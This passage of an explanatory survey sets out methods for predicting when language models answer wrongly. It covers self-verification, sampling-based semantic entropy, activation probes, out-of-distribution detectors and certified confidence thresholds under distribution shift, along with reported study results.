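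Phalod's May 2026 study tested whether this second pass is worth it. Five small models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (the school science set) and TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions). The table gives the results for Qwen-7B, which benefited most.

| Questions | Score | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
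| ARC-Challenge | Average likelihood | 36.9% | 36.2% | 0.9% | 0.56 |
| ARC-Challenge | Summed likelihood | 23.5% | 14.8% | 33.4% | 0.75 |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 27.1% | 12.1% | 46.3% | 0.89 |
| TruthfulQA | Average likelihood | 44.4% | 39.2% | 0.4% | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | Summed likelihood | 37.5% | 25.7% | 11.8% | 0.74 |
| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.3% | 0.67 |

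On ARC-Challenge, when the system answered 80% of the questions, its error rate was 36.9% using average likelihood as the confidence score and 27.1% using self-verification. Summed likelihood reached 23.5% without a second pass. The comparison is slightly uneven because the summed score also chose the answers, while self-verification judged answers chosen by the average score. Self-verification was still better at ranking the answers it judged, and it had a lower error rate than summed likelihood when the system could abstain on half of the questions.

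On TruthfulQA, self-verification trailed summed likelihood on every measure. A user who relied on self-verification and accepted 10% errors could have let the model answer 46% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, but only 0.3% on TruthfulQA. The model, prompt and computation were the same for both tasks, so a good result on one task is weak evidence that a signal will work on another.

Phalod tentatively suggests that a model can notice a slip in its reasoning more easily than a false belief. If it has learned a misconception, it is likely to endorse it again when asked to check. However, the two sets of questions also differ in other ways, and the models differed from one another. TinyLlama's AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.36, so its wrong answers usually got higher scores than its right ones. Rewording the request lowered the figure for Qwen-1.5B from 0.62 to 0.55.

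### Comparing repeated answers

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Self-consistency samples several answers and uses the share that match the most common one as the confidence score. If six out of eight answers are "42", the confidence is 75%. Sampling eight answers takes about eight times as much compute as sampling one.

The extra sampling often gives a good signal. With eight samples per problem, Althoubi measured an AUROC of 0.92 for the smaller Qwen3 model on a set of mathematics problems with reasoning on, and 0.95 with it off. On four other sets of questions, the figures were 0.81 and 0.87.

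Multiple-choice questions limit what this or any other score can achieve, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Its accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)c, and Althoubi shows that the AUROC cannot exceed

K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a).

Google's Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% right on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. By this formula, it could answer only 18% of the questions without guessing, more than half of its correct answers were lucky, and no score could have exceeded 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, which looks better against that limit than against a perfect 1.

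Counting matches works for numbers and option letters, but free text can express one answer in many ways. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this. The method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a separate language model decides. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the simplest version of the formula:

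H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the answers that fall in group k.

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia five times:

- "Canberra"
- "It's Canberra"
- "The capital is Canberra"
- "Sydney"
- "It's Sydney"

There are two meanings, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so the entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or 0.67. If all five answers had meant Canberra, it would have been 0. Treating the five texts as five different answers would give ln 5, or 1.61, the maximum for five answers. *HalluScan* divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, here 0.42.

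*Semantic Energy* (2025) describes another version, which weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. If the three Canberra answers together had 80% of the total probability of all five, the entropy would fall to 0.50.

The method must compare the meanings of the extra answers as well as generate them. Checking every pair of five answers in both directions takes 20 comparisons, and a mistake in any of them can put an answer in the wrong group. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation by sampling only until the estimate is good enough. *Semantic Entropy Probes* trains a small classifier to predict the entropy from the model's internal activity, which avoids most of the sampling after training.

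### Mistakes the model makes every time

Repeated sampling measures a model's uncertainty, not whether its answer is correct. In the example, the model's answers varied, but the most common one was correct. A model that had firmly learned that the capital is Sydney would answer "Sydney" all five times. Its entropy would be 0, so a threshold could accept its wrong answer and reject the first model's correct one.

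Taking more samples can expose a wrong answer only if the model sometimes answers differently. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 70% of the time will repeat it in all of five samples about 17% of the time, but in all of fifteen samples only 0.5% of the time.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They called an error consistent if fifteen sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. They tested how well several scores separated right answers from consistent errors and from other errors, using four models and two sets of factual questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

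| Score | Wavering errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-verification | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy did best on wavering errors and worst on consistent ones. Some of that drop follows from how semantic entropy is defined, since a consistent error has almost no entropy. But token probability and self-verification, which do not depend on repeated samples, also did much worse on consistent errors.

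How well sampling detects errors therefore depends on what share of them are consistent. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.88 for wavering errors and 0.46 for consistent ones. The overall AUROC would be about 0.84 if a tenth of the model's errors were consistent, and about 0.67 if half were. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer wavering errors but about as many consistent ones, sometimes slightly more. On that evidence, sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

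Reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If six of eight answers are wrong and four of those six are identical, the chance is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 40%. Turning reasoning on raised the average chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 38% to 51% for the smaller Qwen3 model on mathematics. Agreement remained a useful signal overall because reasoning also made errors much rarer.

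A second model can expose some consistent errors, because different models tend to make different ones. Llama 3.1 70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues fed one model's answers to another and combined probes on both models, which improved detection of consistent errors in every test. When the second model was much larger, the best combination relied mostly or entirely on it. This was hardly self-assessment any more, and a user with access to the larger model might prefer to have it answer the question.

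### Reading internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe takes these numbers as input. To train one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations, and label each example by whether the model answered correctly.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used one of the simplest kinds. They averaged the activations for questions the model answered correctly (μ₁) and for those it answered incorrectly (μ₀), then drew a line from the second average to the first. With w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ as the midpoint, the score for a new question with activations h is

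(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

which is the new question's position along that line. Training took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor once the activations were available. A few thousand labelled questions were enough to match the results from nearly 50,000, and 160 already gave a robust score. Using the probe costs almost nothing, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies do not usually give to users of their models.

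Some probes read the finished answer. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared such probes with the probability that each of six models assigned to its answer. The raw probabilities had calibration errors of 0.15 to 0.22, while the probes' errors were about 0.07. Correcting the raw probabilities against past results did about as well on calibration. The probes were better at telling good outputs from bad ones, most clearly for tool calls, which are requests a model sends to other software. They had almost no advantage when the task was to summarise scientific papers.

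Other probes use only the question, before the model has written anything, so they could prevent attempts that would fail. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tests this on 444 programming tasks, of which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 40% at the first attempt. The probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.88. Tasks with longer descriptions tend to be harder, but length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.66, and the probe still reached 0.84 after Di Cicco controlled for length.

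Length is a rather weak baseline, though. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) also predicted success on programming tasks from the same benchmark, and compared its probes with a classifier that saw only which words the task contained. For one small coding model, the probe scored 0.91 and the word classifier 0.86. For a small reasoning model, the word classifier was slightly ahead, 0.83 to 0.81. Much of what a probe picks up may therefore be that some kinds of task are hard, which anyone could learn from the text.

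Kazei found something similar with factual questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correctness at most three percentage points more accurately than the best classifier without access to the model's activity. That classifier could use the question's subject and its author's estimate of its difficulty. For Llama 3.2 3B, however, the probe was 21 to 25 points more accurate than the best such classifier on two standard sets of questions, so the model's activity did contain information about its own knowledge.

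Predicting success from the question also gets harder when the model reasons at length. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems at three levels of reasoning effort. Its accuracy rose from 87% at the lowest level to 92% at the highest, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe recovered most of the loss, reaching 0.76, so the information was still present.

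### Moving a probe to new subjects

A general assistant gets questions on every subject, so a probe has to work on questions unlike those it was trained on. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on other question sets without retraining. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the six models. The text classifier was trained on the same trivia questions, but its only input was their wording.

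| Test questions | Stated percentage | Text classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.50–0.64 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.73–0.83 |
| People's birth years | 0.50–0.64 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.50–0.76 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Simple sums | 0.50–0.91 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Olympic medals | 0.50–0.67 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

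The text classifier matched the probe on trivia but was usually much worse on other factual questions. This suggests that the classifier had learned patterns specific to trivia, while the probe had found something more general about what the model knows. On word problems, the probe performed close to chance. Probes trained on mathematics can find a usable signal for it in the models' activations, but that signal lies in a different direction from the one for trivia.

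Probes have mostly transferred less well in other studies. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 for probes trained only on TruthfulQA and tested on three other sets of questions. Training on three sets at once improved results on a new one by 23 to 42 percentage points for three recent models. Probes trained on trivia may transfer better for the same reason, since trivia covers many subjects and leaves fewer narrow patterns to exploit. Even so, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes transferred reasonably well between sets of questions in the same field, but not consistently from one field to another.

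One cause is that probes learn shortcuts. If a model's wrong trivia answers tend to be longer than its right ones, a probe can score well by measuring length, then fail where that pattern does not hold. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was accurate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not predict the label from length or style alone.

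This improved transfer in five of six tests, but scores reached only 0.68 to 0.74 on one new set of questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on another. The models had two or three billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. In the tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the probe for the 70-billion-parameter model worked across the most pairs of subjects.

A score's percentages may be wrong in a new setting even when it ranks answers well there. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals on Google's Gemma-3 models and applied it to the Olmo-3 models. The calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for a combination fitted on Olmo-3. Anyone who kept the old threshold would have got a very different error rate from the one they planned for.

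### The "can't answer" default

Probes show that a model's activity contains information about its chances of success, but not whether the model uses that information when answering. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They looked for features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) and tested them by strengthening or suppressing them.

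One group of features, active by default whenever a user talks to the assistant, makes the model respond that it can't answer. Familiar names and topics activate "known answer" features, which switch these "can't answer" features off. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it responded that it could find no record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random.

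The mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact in question. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had partly activated the "known answer" features, which weakened the model's default of declining to answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model sometimes declined. When asked about a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention.

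These are case studies of one model, and the researchers often needed strong interventions to change its replies. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. But Kazei notes that Javier Ferrando and colleagues also found that features for known entities suppress refusals in Google's Gemma 2.

In Kazei's own experiments, a different cue, possibly the year in the question, seemed to trigger abstention. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 of the 784 questions, and all 147 were about events after its training data ended. Nearly every question about such events mentioned a year. The model never declined obscure questions about earlier events, though it got two-thirds of them wrong.

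Kazei also found a direction in the model's activity that controls whether a reply opens like a refusal. Pushing the activity one way made every tested reply open like a refusal, but about two thirds of them went on to give an answer. Pushing it the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the correct answers intact. The direction changed whether the model attempted an answer, without changing which questions it could answer correctly.

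## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Besides computing a confidence score, a system can try to predict failure by comparing a new task with familiar ones, on the assumption that models do worse on unfamiliar material. An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source or population than the data developers used to train or test the system. For example, if a model built to summarise news articles received a cooking recipe, a detector could flag the recipe as unfamiliar and stop the model before it wrote anything.

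### How a detector works

Developers build a detector in four steps:

1. They collect a reference set of familiar inputs, usually the model's training data.
2. They represent each input as a list of numbers, usually the activations in one of the model's last layers.
3. They choose a score that should be higher for inputs that resemble the reference set.
4. They set a cut-off and flag every input that scores below it.

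The usual cut-off lets 95% of familiar inputs through, and the detector's miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also get through. Researchers also report the AUROC, which here measures how well the detector tells familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

For a classifier, the simplest score is the highest probability it gives to any class c:

s(x) = max_c p(c | x)

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this score, the maximum softmax probability, in 2016. Softmax is the step that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. The maximum softmax probability relies on the classifier being unsure about unfamiliar inputs. If a skin-lesion classifier gave a photograph of a dog a 55% chance of being benign, the detector would probably flag it. But the classifier might instead give it 99% if the dog's coat shared the features that distinguish benign lesions.

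The Mahalanobis distance uses the activations h instead:

s(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the activations for class c, and Σ is their covariance, which measures how much they vary and how they vary together. The formula gives the squared distance to the nearest class average, with more weight on deviations in directions where familiar inputs vary little. Suppose there is one class, centred on zero, with two independent activations whose standard deviations are 4 and 1. An input at (4, 0) has a squared distance of 1, while an input at (0, 3) has a squared distance of 9, even though its straight-line distance from the centre is shorter. If the familiar inputs follow a normal distribution, 95% of them have a squared distance below 6, so a detector with that threshold flags only the input at (0, 3). The method relies on each class forming one roughly oval cloud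 and on unfamiliar inputs falling outside all the clouds.

Another method is to model the familiar inputs and flag those with a low probability, but even a perfect model can detect unfamiliar inputs less well than a simple rule. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which familiar numbers follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers gives the highest probability to values near 0, so it rates 0.5 as more familiar than −1, even when the 0.5 came from the unfamiliar distribution and the −1 from the familiar one. Its AUROC is about 0.86. Treating lower numbers as more familiar gives 0.92, although that rule describes the familiar data very badly.

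The likelihood ratio corrects this by comparing two models, one of familiar inputs and one of other inputs:

s(x) = log p_familiar(x) − log p_other(x)

In the example this equals 2 − 2x, which correctly ranks the numbers from low to high. But it requires a good model of the unfamiliar inputs, which developers seldom have. For language models, they can use a fine-tuned model for the familiar inputs and the general model it was tuned from for the unfamiliar ones. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust the Typical* that this takes a lot of computation and assumes that the general model covers every kind of anomaly.

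### From fixed lists of requests to language models

In older dialogue systems, it was easy to say which inputs were out of scope. A bank's automated assistant might support a fixed list of requests, such as checking a balance or blocking a lost card, and a classifier matched each message to one of them. A message that matched none was certain to fail because the system had no function to handle it. People could therefore label test messages as in or out of scope without knowing anything about the classifier. In 2019, Stefan Larson and colleagues released a test with 150 kinds of supported request and a separate set of out-of-scope messages. The classifiers they tested handled supported requests well but struggled to recognise the out-of-scope messages.

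A language model has no such list and lacks most of what the scores above require. It has no class labels from which to compute the averages μ_c. The closest equivalent to a class is the next token, and a model may have hundreds of thousands of tokens to choose from. Because its output is free text, it may spread its probability over many good wordings even when the task is familiar.

The reference set is even harder to replace. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, point out that training data is often secret, and too large to process even when it is public. A small sample could easily be unrepresentative. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, note that developers train these models in several phases, so it is unclear which data should count as familiar. It is also hard to find test inputs that are unfamiliar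 to a model trained on so much data.

Early work avoided these problems by studying models trained for a single task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), Ren, Luo and colleagues built a detector for models that summarise or translate. They averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text and computed the Mahalanobis distance between that average and those of the training texts. They also used the detector to withhold outputs likely to be poor. One of their summarisers, trained on BBC articles, often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

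### Newer detectors for text

Averaging a text's token representations can hide what is unusual about it. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the average can tell them apart.

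AP-OOD replaces the plain average with several weighted ones. For each, it learns a direction w and gives a token with activations z a weight proportional to exp(β z·w), so tokens whose activations point along w count for more. It then compares each weighted average with the corresponding value for the whole reference set and adds up the squared differences. When β = 0, every token has the same weight, and with enough directions the method becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

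Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a summariser trained on BBC articles. The table shows the miss rates of three methods on four kinds of unfamiliar text. Perplexity, which falls as the average likelihood per token rises, is calculated from the model's summary. The other two methods use the model's activations for the input.

| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
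| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 78% | 92% | 13% |
| Articles from 38 publications | 79% | 64% | 6% |
| Reddit posts | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| Casual dialogues | 47% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Average | 63% | 40% | 5% |

The older methods could already recognise dialogues, and the largest gain was on news from other outlets. The improvement was small on English–French translation, where AP-OOD missed 70% of unfamiliar texts on average, compared with 77% for perplexity. Its miss rate ranged from 26% on texts about computing to 94% on one set of news articles. These figures measure how well the detector recognises a text's source, not how often the model summarises or translates the text badly. Hofmann and colleagues also applied the method to a tiny general-purpose language model, but they leave large ones to future work.

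Developers of a general assistant can avoid the problem of secret training data by choosing their own reference set. Ganguly and colleagues do this to block harmful prompts, using about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public collections. Three models each turn a prompt into a list of numbers, and for each model the detector computes four measures of how closely the prompt is surrounded by reference prompts. It then estimates how typical these twelve measures are. Training the detector requires no harmful examples, and 500 harmless ones are enough for good results on most tests.

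Ganguly and colleagues report how many harmless prompts this detector flags when its cut-off is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, its better version flagged 2% of harmless prompts, while the best competing safety system flagged 52%. On Civil Comments, a set of online comments, it did slightly worse than Google's Perspective API, flagging 17% of harmless prompts compared with 14%.

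The test on tweets may also have been too easy. The harmless examples came from collections of instructions for chatbots, so a detector could do well partly by distinguishing tweets from instructions. On two sets of harmful questions to chatbots, BeaverTails and XSTest, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.73, and several ordinary safety classifiers did better. A harmful question in plain English probably looks much like a harmless one. Requests beyond a model's competence pose a similar problem, since a request for a program that no one can write may be worded much like a request for an easy one.

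Liu and colleagues instead apply out-of-distribution methods to each token that the model writes. They treat the choice of the next token as a classification, and measure how far the final-layer activations z would have to move before another token took first place. For the top token a and an alternative c, this distance is

|(w_a − w_c)·z + b_a − b_c| / ‖w_a − w_c‖

where w and b are the weights and bias that the model uses to compute each token's raw score. The detector averages the distance over likely alternatives, scales it by how far z lies from a central point, and averages the results over the whole reply. A low value suggests that the reply is wrong.

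The original method used the average of the training activations as the central point. Liu and colleagues instead use the point where the model's scores for all tokens are as equal as possible, which they can calculate from the weights alone. In a test with a related score, this point worked better than an average estimated from example questions (AUROC 0.66 compared with 0.63).

They tested two models, with three and seven billion parameters, on one set of common-sense questions and two of mathematics. The AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.78, which was 0.01 to 0.04 higher than the best existing method's in each test. Generating text took about 2% longer. The advantage can shrink on trivia, where answers are often a few tokens long.

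This score is useful, but it no longer compares anything with a reference set. It measures how firmly the model chose each token, so it is another confidence score. Like other confidence scores, it may well be poor at detecting mistakes that a model makes every time.

### Unfamiliar tasks and failed tasks

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a perfect detector of failure. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct:

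D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) is the right one. For a model that always gives the same output for the same input, this is its competence. The table shows how scope and familiarity can come apart, using a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, including cats, frogs and ships.

| | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | An ordinary photograph of a frog, labelled "ship" |
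| **Unfamiliar** | A heavily brightened photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | A picture of a dinosaur, which has no correct label among the ten |

A detector of unfamiliar inputs would wrongly accept the frog and wrongly reject the bright cat. It is also unclear how bright a photograph must be to count as unfamiliar. In the experiments by Guérin and colleagues, the classifier was right 94% of the time on unchanged photographs, 80% after a moderate increase in brightness, 55% after a larger one and 38% after the largest. Flagging every moderately brightened photograph would reject four correct answers for each error it caught.

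Language models can fail on familiar kinds of input and succeed on unfamiliar ones. A model studied by Zhou and colleagues failed at "Add 3913 and 92", though its training data surely contained many such sums. A coding agent, however, can repair a program written after the agent's training ended. Much of a general model's value comes from tasks that its training data does not contain, and a strict detector would block them.

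Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by giving it the true source of every image, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. When the unfamiliar images came from entirely new classes, which the classifier cannot label correctly, the detector typically still missed more than 7% of the errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

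The 7% figure comes from tests with a large share of unfamiliar images, and it could be far higher in ordinary use. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar and all fail, and 6% of the other 9,900 also fail. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch 100 errors and miss 594, or 86% of the total.

Guérin and colleagues recommend judging detectors by which of the model's errors they catch. They also suggest removing from the reference set any training example that the model gets wrong. With one simple detector, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with no noticeable increase in false alarms. The gain is small, but the change is sensible because it limits the reference set to tasks the model can do, rather than including every task it has seen.

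### Whether detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs at all

Li and colleagues object instead that most detectors are not good at recognising unfamiliar inputs. A classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its classes, and those features may not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The researchers trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.54.

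Even when the activations contain the necessary information, the detector may not isolate the features that carry it. Li and colleagues tested four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they restricted the Mahalanobis score to the features that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, its AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But choosing those features required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best features for one kind of image made the detector worse on others.

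Scores based on the classifier's probabilities have a separate problem because they measure how uncertain the label is, which can differ from how unfamiliar the input is. The label is uncertain when a familiar photograph contains several objects, but an unfamiliar texture may still get a confident label. Across 14 image models, these scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

The same happened with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The detectors failed to flag more than nine in ten sentence pairs from two other collections. However, one of those collections, SNLI, poses the same task with different sentences, so the model may well have judged many of its pairs correctly. A user would want the detectors to let those pairs through. Similarly, a model's uncertainty about a photograph with several objects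 is a reasonable sign that its label may be wrong, even though it is a poor sign that the photograph is unfamiliar. Part of this evidence therefore suggests that these methods are poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but not that they are poor at predicting failure.

The usual remedies were of limited help. Larger models trained on more data were better at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but even the largest models' activations could not separate them fully. Methods that measure a model's uncertainty about its own parameters became worse with more training data, because the extra data reduced that uncertainty without providing any information about other inputs.

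Some apparent failures are mistakes in the test. Balachandran (2026) calls this more practical criticism complementary to the ones above and gives an example in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. One detector of unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.33, much worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, but the model had trained on memos and the reference set also contained them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC was 0.91.

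The corrected tests still support Li and colleagues on one point. A classifier trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs almost always separated them from familiar inputs better than a detector without such examples, though the gap varied a lot. For four types of document, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.86 to 0.94 and the classifier scored 0.96 to 0.99. For online posts about Macintosh hardware, no detector without examples scored above 0.60, while the classifier scored 0.88.

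Recent benchmarks show the same unevenness. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. The best detector given no unfamiliar examples had an average AUROC of 0.53, although detectors commonly exceed 0.85 on standard image tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) draws its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set, and every supervised classifier and detector it tested missed most of them. A good result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will do elsewhere.

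### Systems with a narrow job

Detectors are most useful when a system has one defined job, as the old dialogue systems did. Its developers can then say what is out of scope and collect examples, which removes much of the difficulty Li and colleagues describe. If the system has no valid response to anything outside its job, it is also certain to fail on any out-of-scope input.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) had a large language model write the out-of-scope examples, then trained a smaller model to sort inputs as acceptable, unacceptable or out of scope. One version checked online comments for toxicity, and another checked chatbot replies for one category of harm, unethical but non-violent behaviour. The table shows the miss rates. The last column is for a model trained on real examples from the out-of-scope data, which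 developers would not normally have.

| Job | Out-of-scope inputs | Maximum softmax probability | Synthetic examples | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Mathematics problems | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | Programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | Film reviews | 92% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Harmful replies | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 90% | 56% | 22% |
| Harmful replies | Discrimination and hate speech | 93% | 66% | 51% |

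Synthetic examples worked perfectly for mathematics and code, which look nothing like comments. They worked much less well for other categories of harm, where even real examples left many misses. Training on synthetic examples of sexual content, drugs and weapons also reduced accuracy on the system's intended task from 84% to 69%, whereas accuracy stayed between 89% and 94% with toxic comments.

Abbas and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of out-of-scope input, so the perfect scores do not measure performance on inputs that nobody had anticipated. Li and colleagues tested such inputs on a small image classifier for keyboards and porcupines, which was trained with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The classifier rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice.

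Detectors can also show that a system's inputs have changed. This matters because a confidence threshold is reliable only while new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. Detecting a change across many inputs is easier than judging a single input. If a detector normally flags 5% of inputs and then flags 150 of the latest 1,000, the inputs have almost certainly changed, even if the detector is often wrong about individual ones. The operators would still need to check a sample of recent answers, because the new tasks could be harder, easier or about as difficult as before.

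## What can be proved when tasks are unfamiliar

A threshold certified on past tasks carries no guarantee for new tasks of a different kind, even if the distribution of confidence scores stays the same. Suppose a coding assistant gives 600 of 1,000 calibration tasks a score of 0.9 and the other 400 a score of 0.6. If 18 of the 600 high-scoring answers are wrong, the Clopper–Pearson bound for a threshold of 0.9 puts the selective risk below 5%, with 95% confidence. Then a popular software library renames many of its functions. The assistant scores the next 1,000 tasks in the same proportions, but 240 of the 600 high-scoring answers use the old names and fail. Coverage is still 60%, so an operator who monitored only the scores would not notice that the selective risk had risen from 3% to 40%.

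The standard methods for certifying a threshold, including conformal risk control, assume that past and future tasks are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. A weaker guarantee is possible if the mix of tasks changes by a limited amount. If the selective risk on familiar tasks is at most r, and new kinds of task make up at most a share q of the answered tasks, the overall selective risk is at most (1 − q)r + q. With r at 5% and q at 10%, that bound is 14.5%. But calculating it requires knowing q, which detectors of unfamiliar inputs are not reliable enough to measure.

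*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often certified thresholds fail. Language models chose from a list of options, as a system that routes support tickets does, and the researchers changed the input in ten ways. One change removed the right option from every list, so any answer was wrong. The thresholds were meant to keep the error rate below 10%, with 90% confidence. If the new tasks had resembled the calibration tasks, the error rate should have exceeded that limit in at most about three of 27 tests. It did so in 5 to 15 tests when the score was the model's highest probability, and in 3 to 5 when the researchers used a score trained to predict errors. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for changes absent from the calibration data.

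Monitoring can catch some of these changes. One test compared how often the model picked each option with the usual frequencies. It detected 95% to 99% of changes in the mix of right answers, while confidence monitors missed them. But a general assistant has no fixed list of options to count. Operators can also recalibrate, though this requires correct answers to some of the new tasks. Salem and colleagues restored their guarantees this way after a change of prompt.

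### Learning without mistakes

Some researchers have looked for learning methods with guarantees that hold for any sequence of inputs. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, proposed a framework called KWIK, after the initials of the title. The learner starts with a hypothesis class H, a set of candidate rules for turning inputs into outputs, and one of these rules is correct. Each round has three steps:

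1. An adversary picks an input.
2. The learner predicts the output or replies "I don't know".
3. If the learner replied "I don't know", it sees the right output.

A run fails if even one prediction is wrong, and the probability of failure must stay below a small number δ. The number of "I don't know" replies must also stay below a fixed limit, however long the run lasts.

If H is finite and the outputs contain no noise, an enumeration algorithm meets both conditions. The learner keeps a list of all hypotheses that fit the examples so far. When they agree on an input, it outputs their shared prediction. When they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", is shown the correct output, and deletes every hypothesis that predicted something else. Each refusal removes at least one hypothesis and never the correct one, so the learner refuses at most |H| − 1 times.

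Li, Littman and Walsh illustrate this with a bar. One regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he or she is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. If the regulars are Ann, Bob and Cat, there are six hypotheses about who plays which part. In the table, Cat is the instigator and Ann the peacemaker.

| Night | Present | Hypotheses predicting a fight | Learner's reply | Outcome | Hypotheses left |
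|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, Bob, Cat | 0 of 6 | No fight | No fight | 6 |
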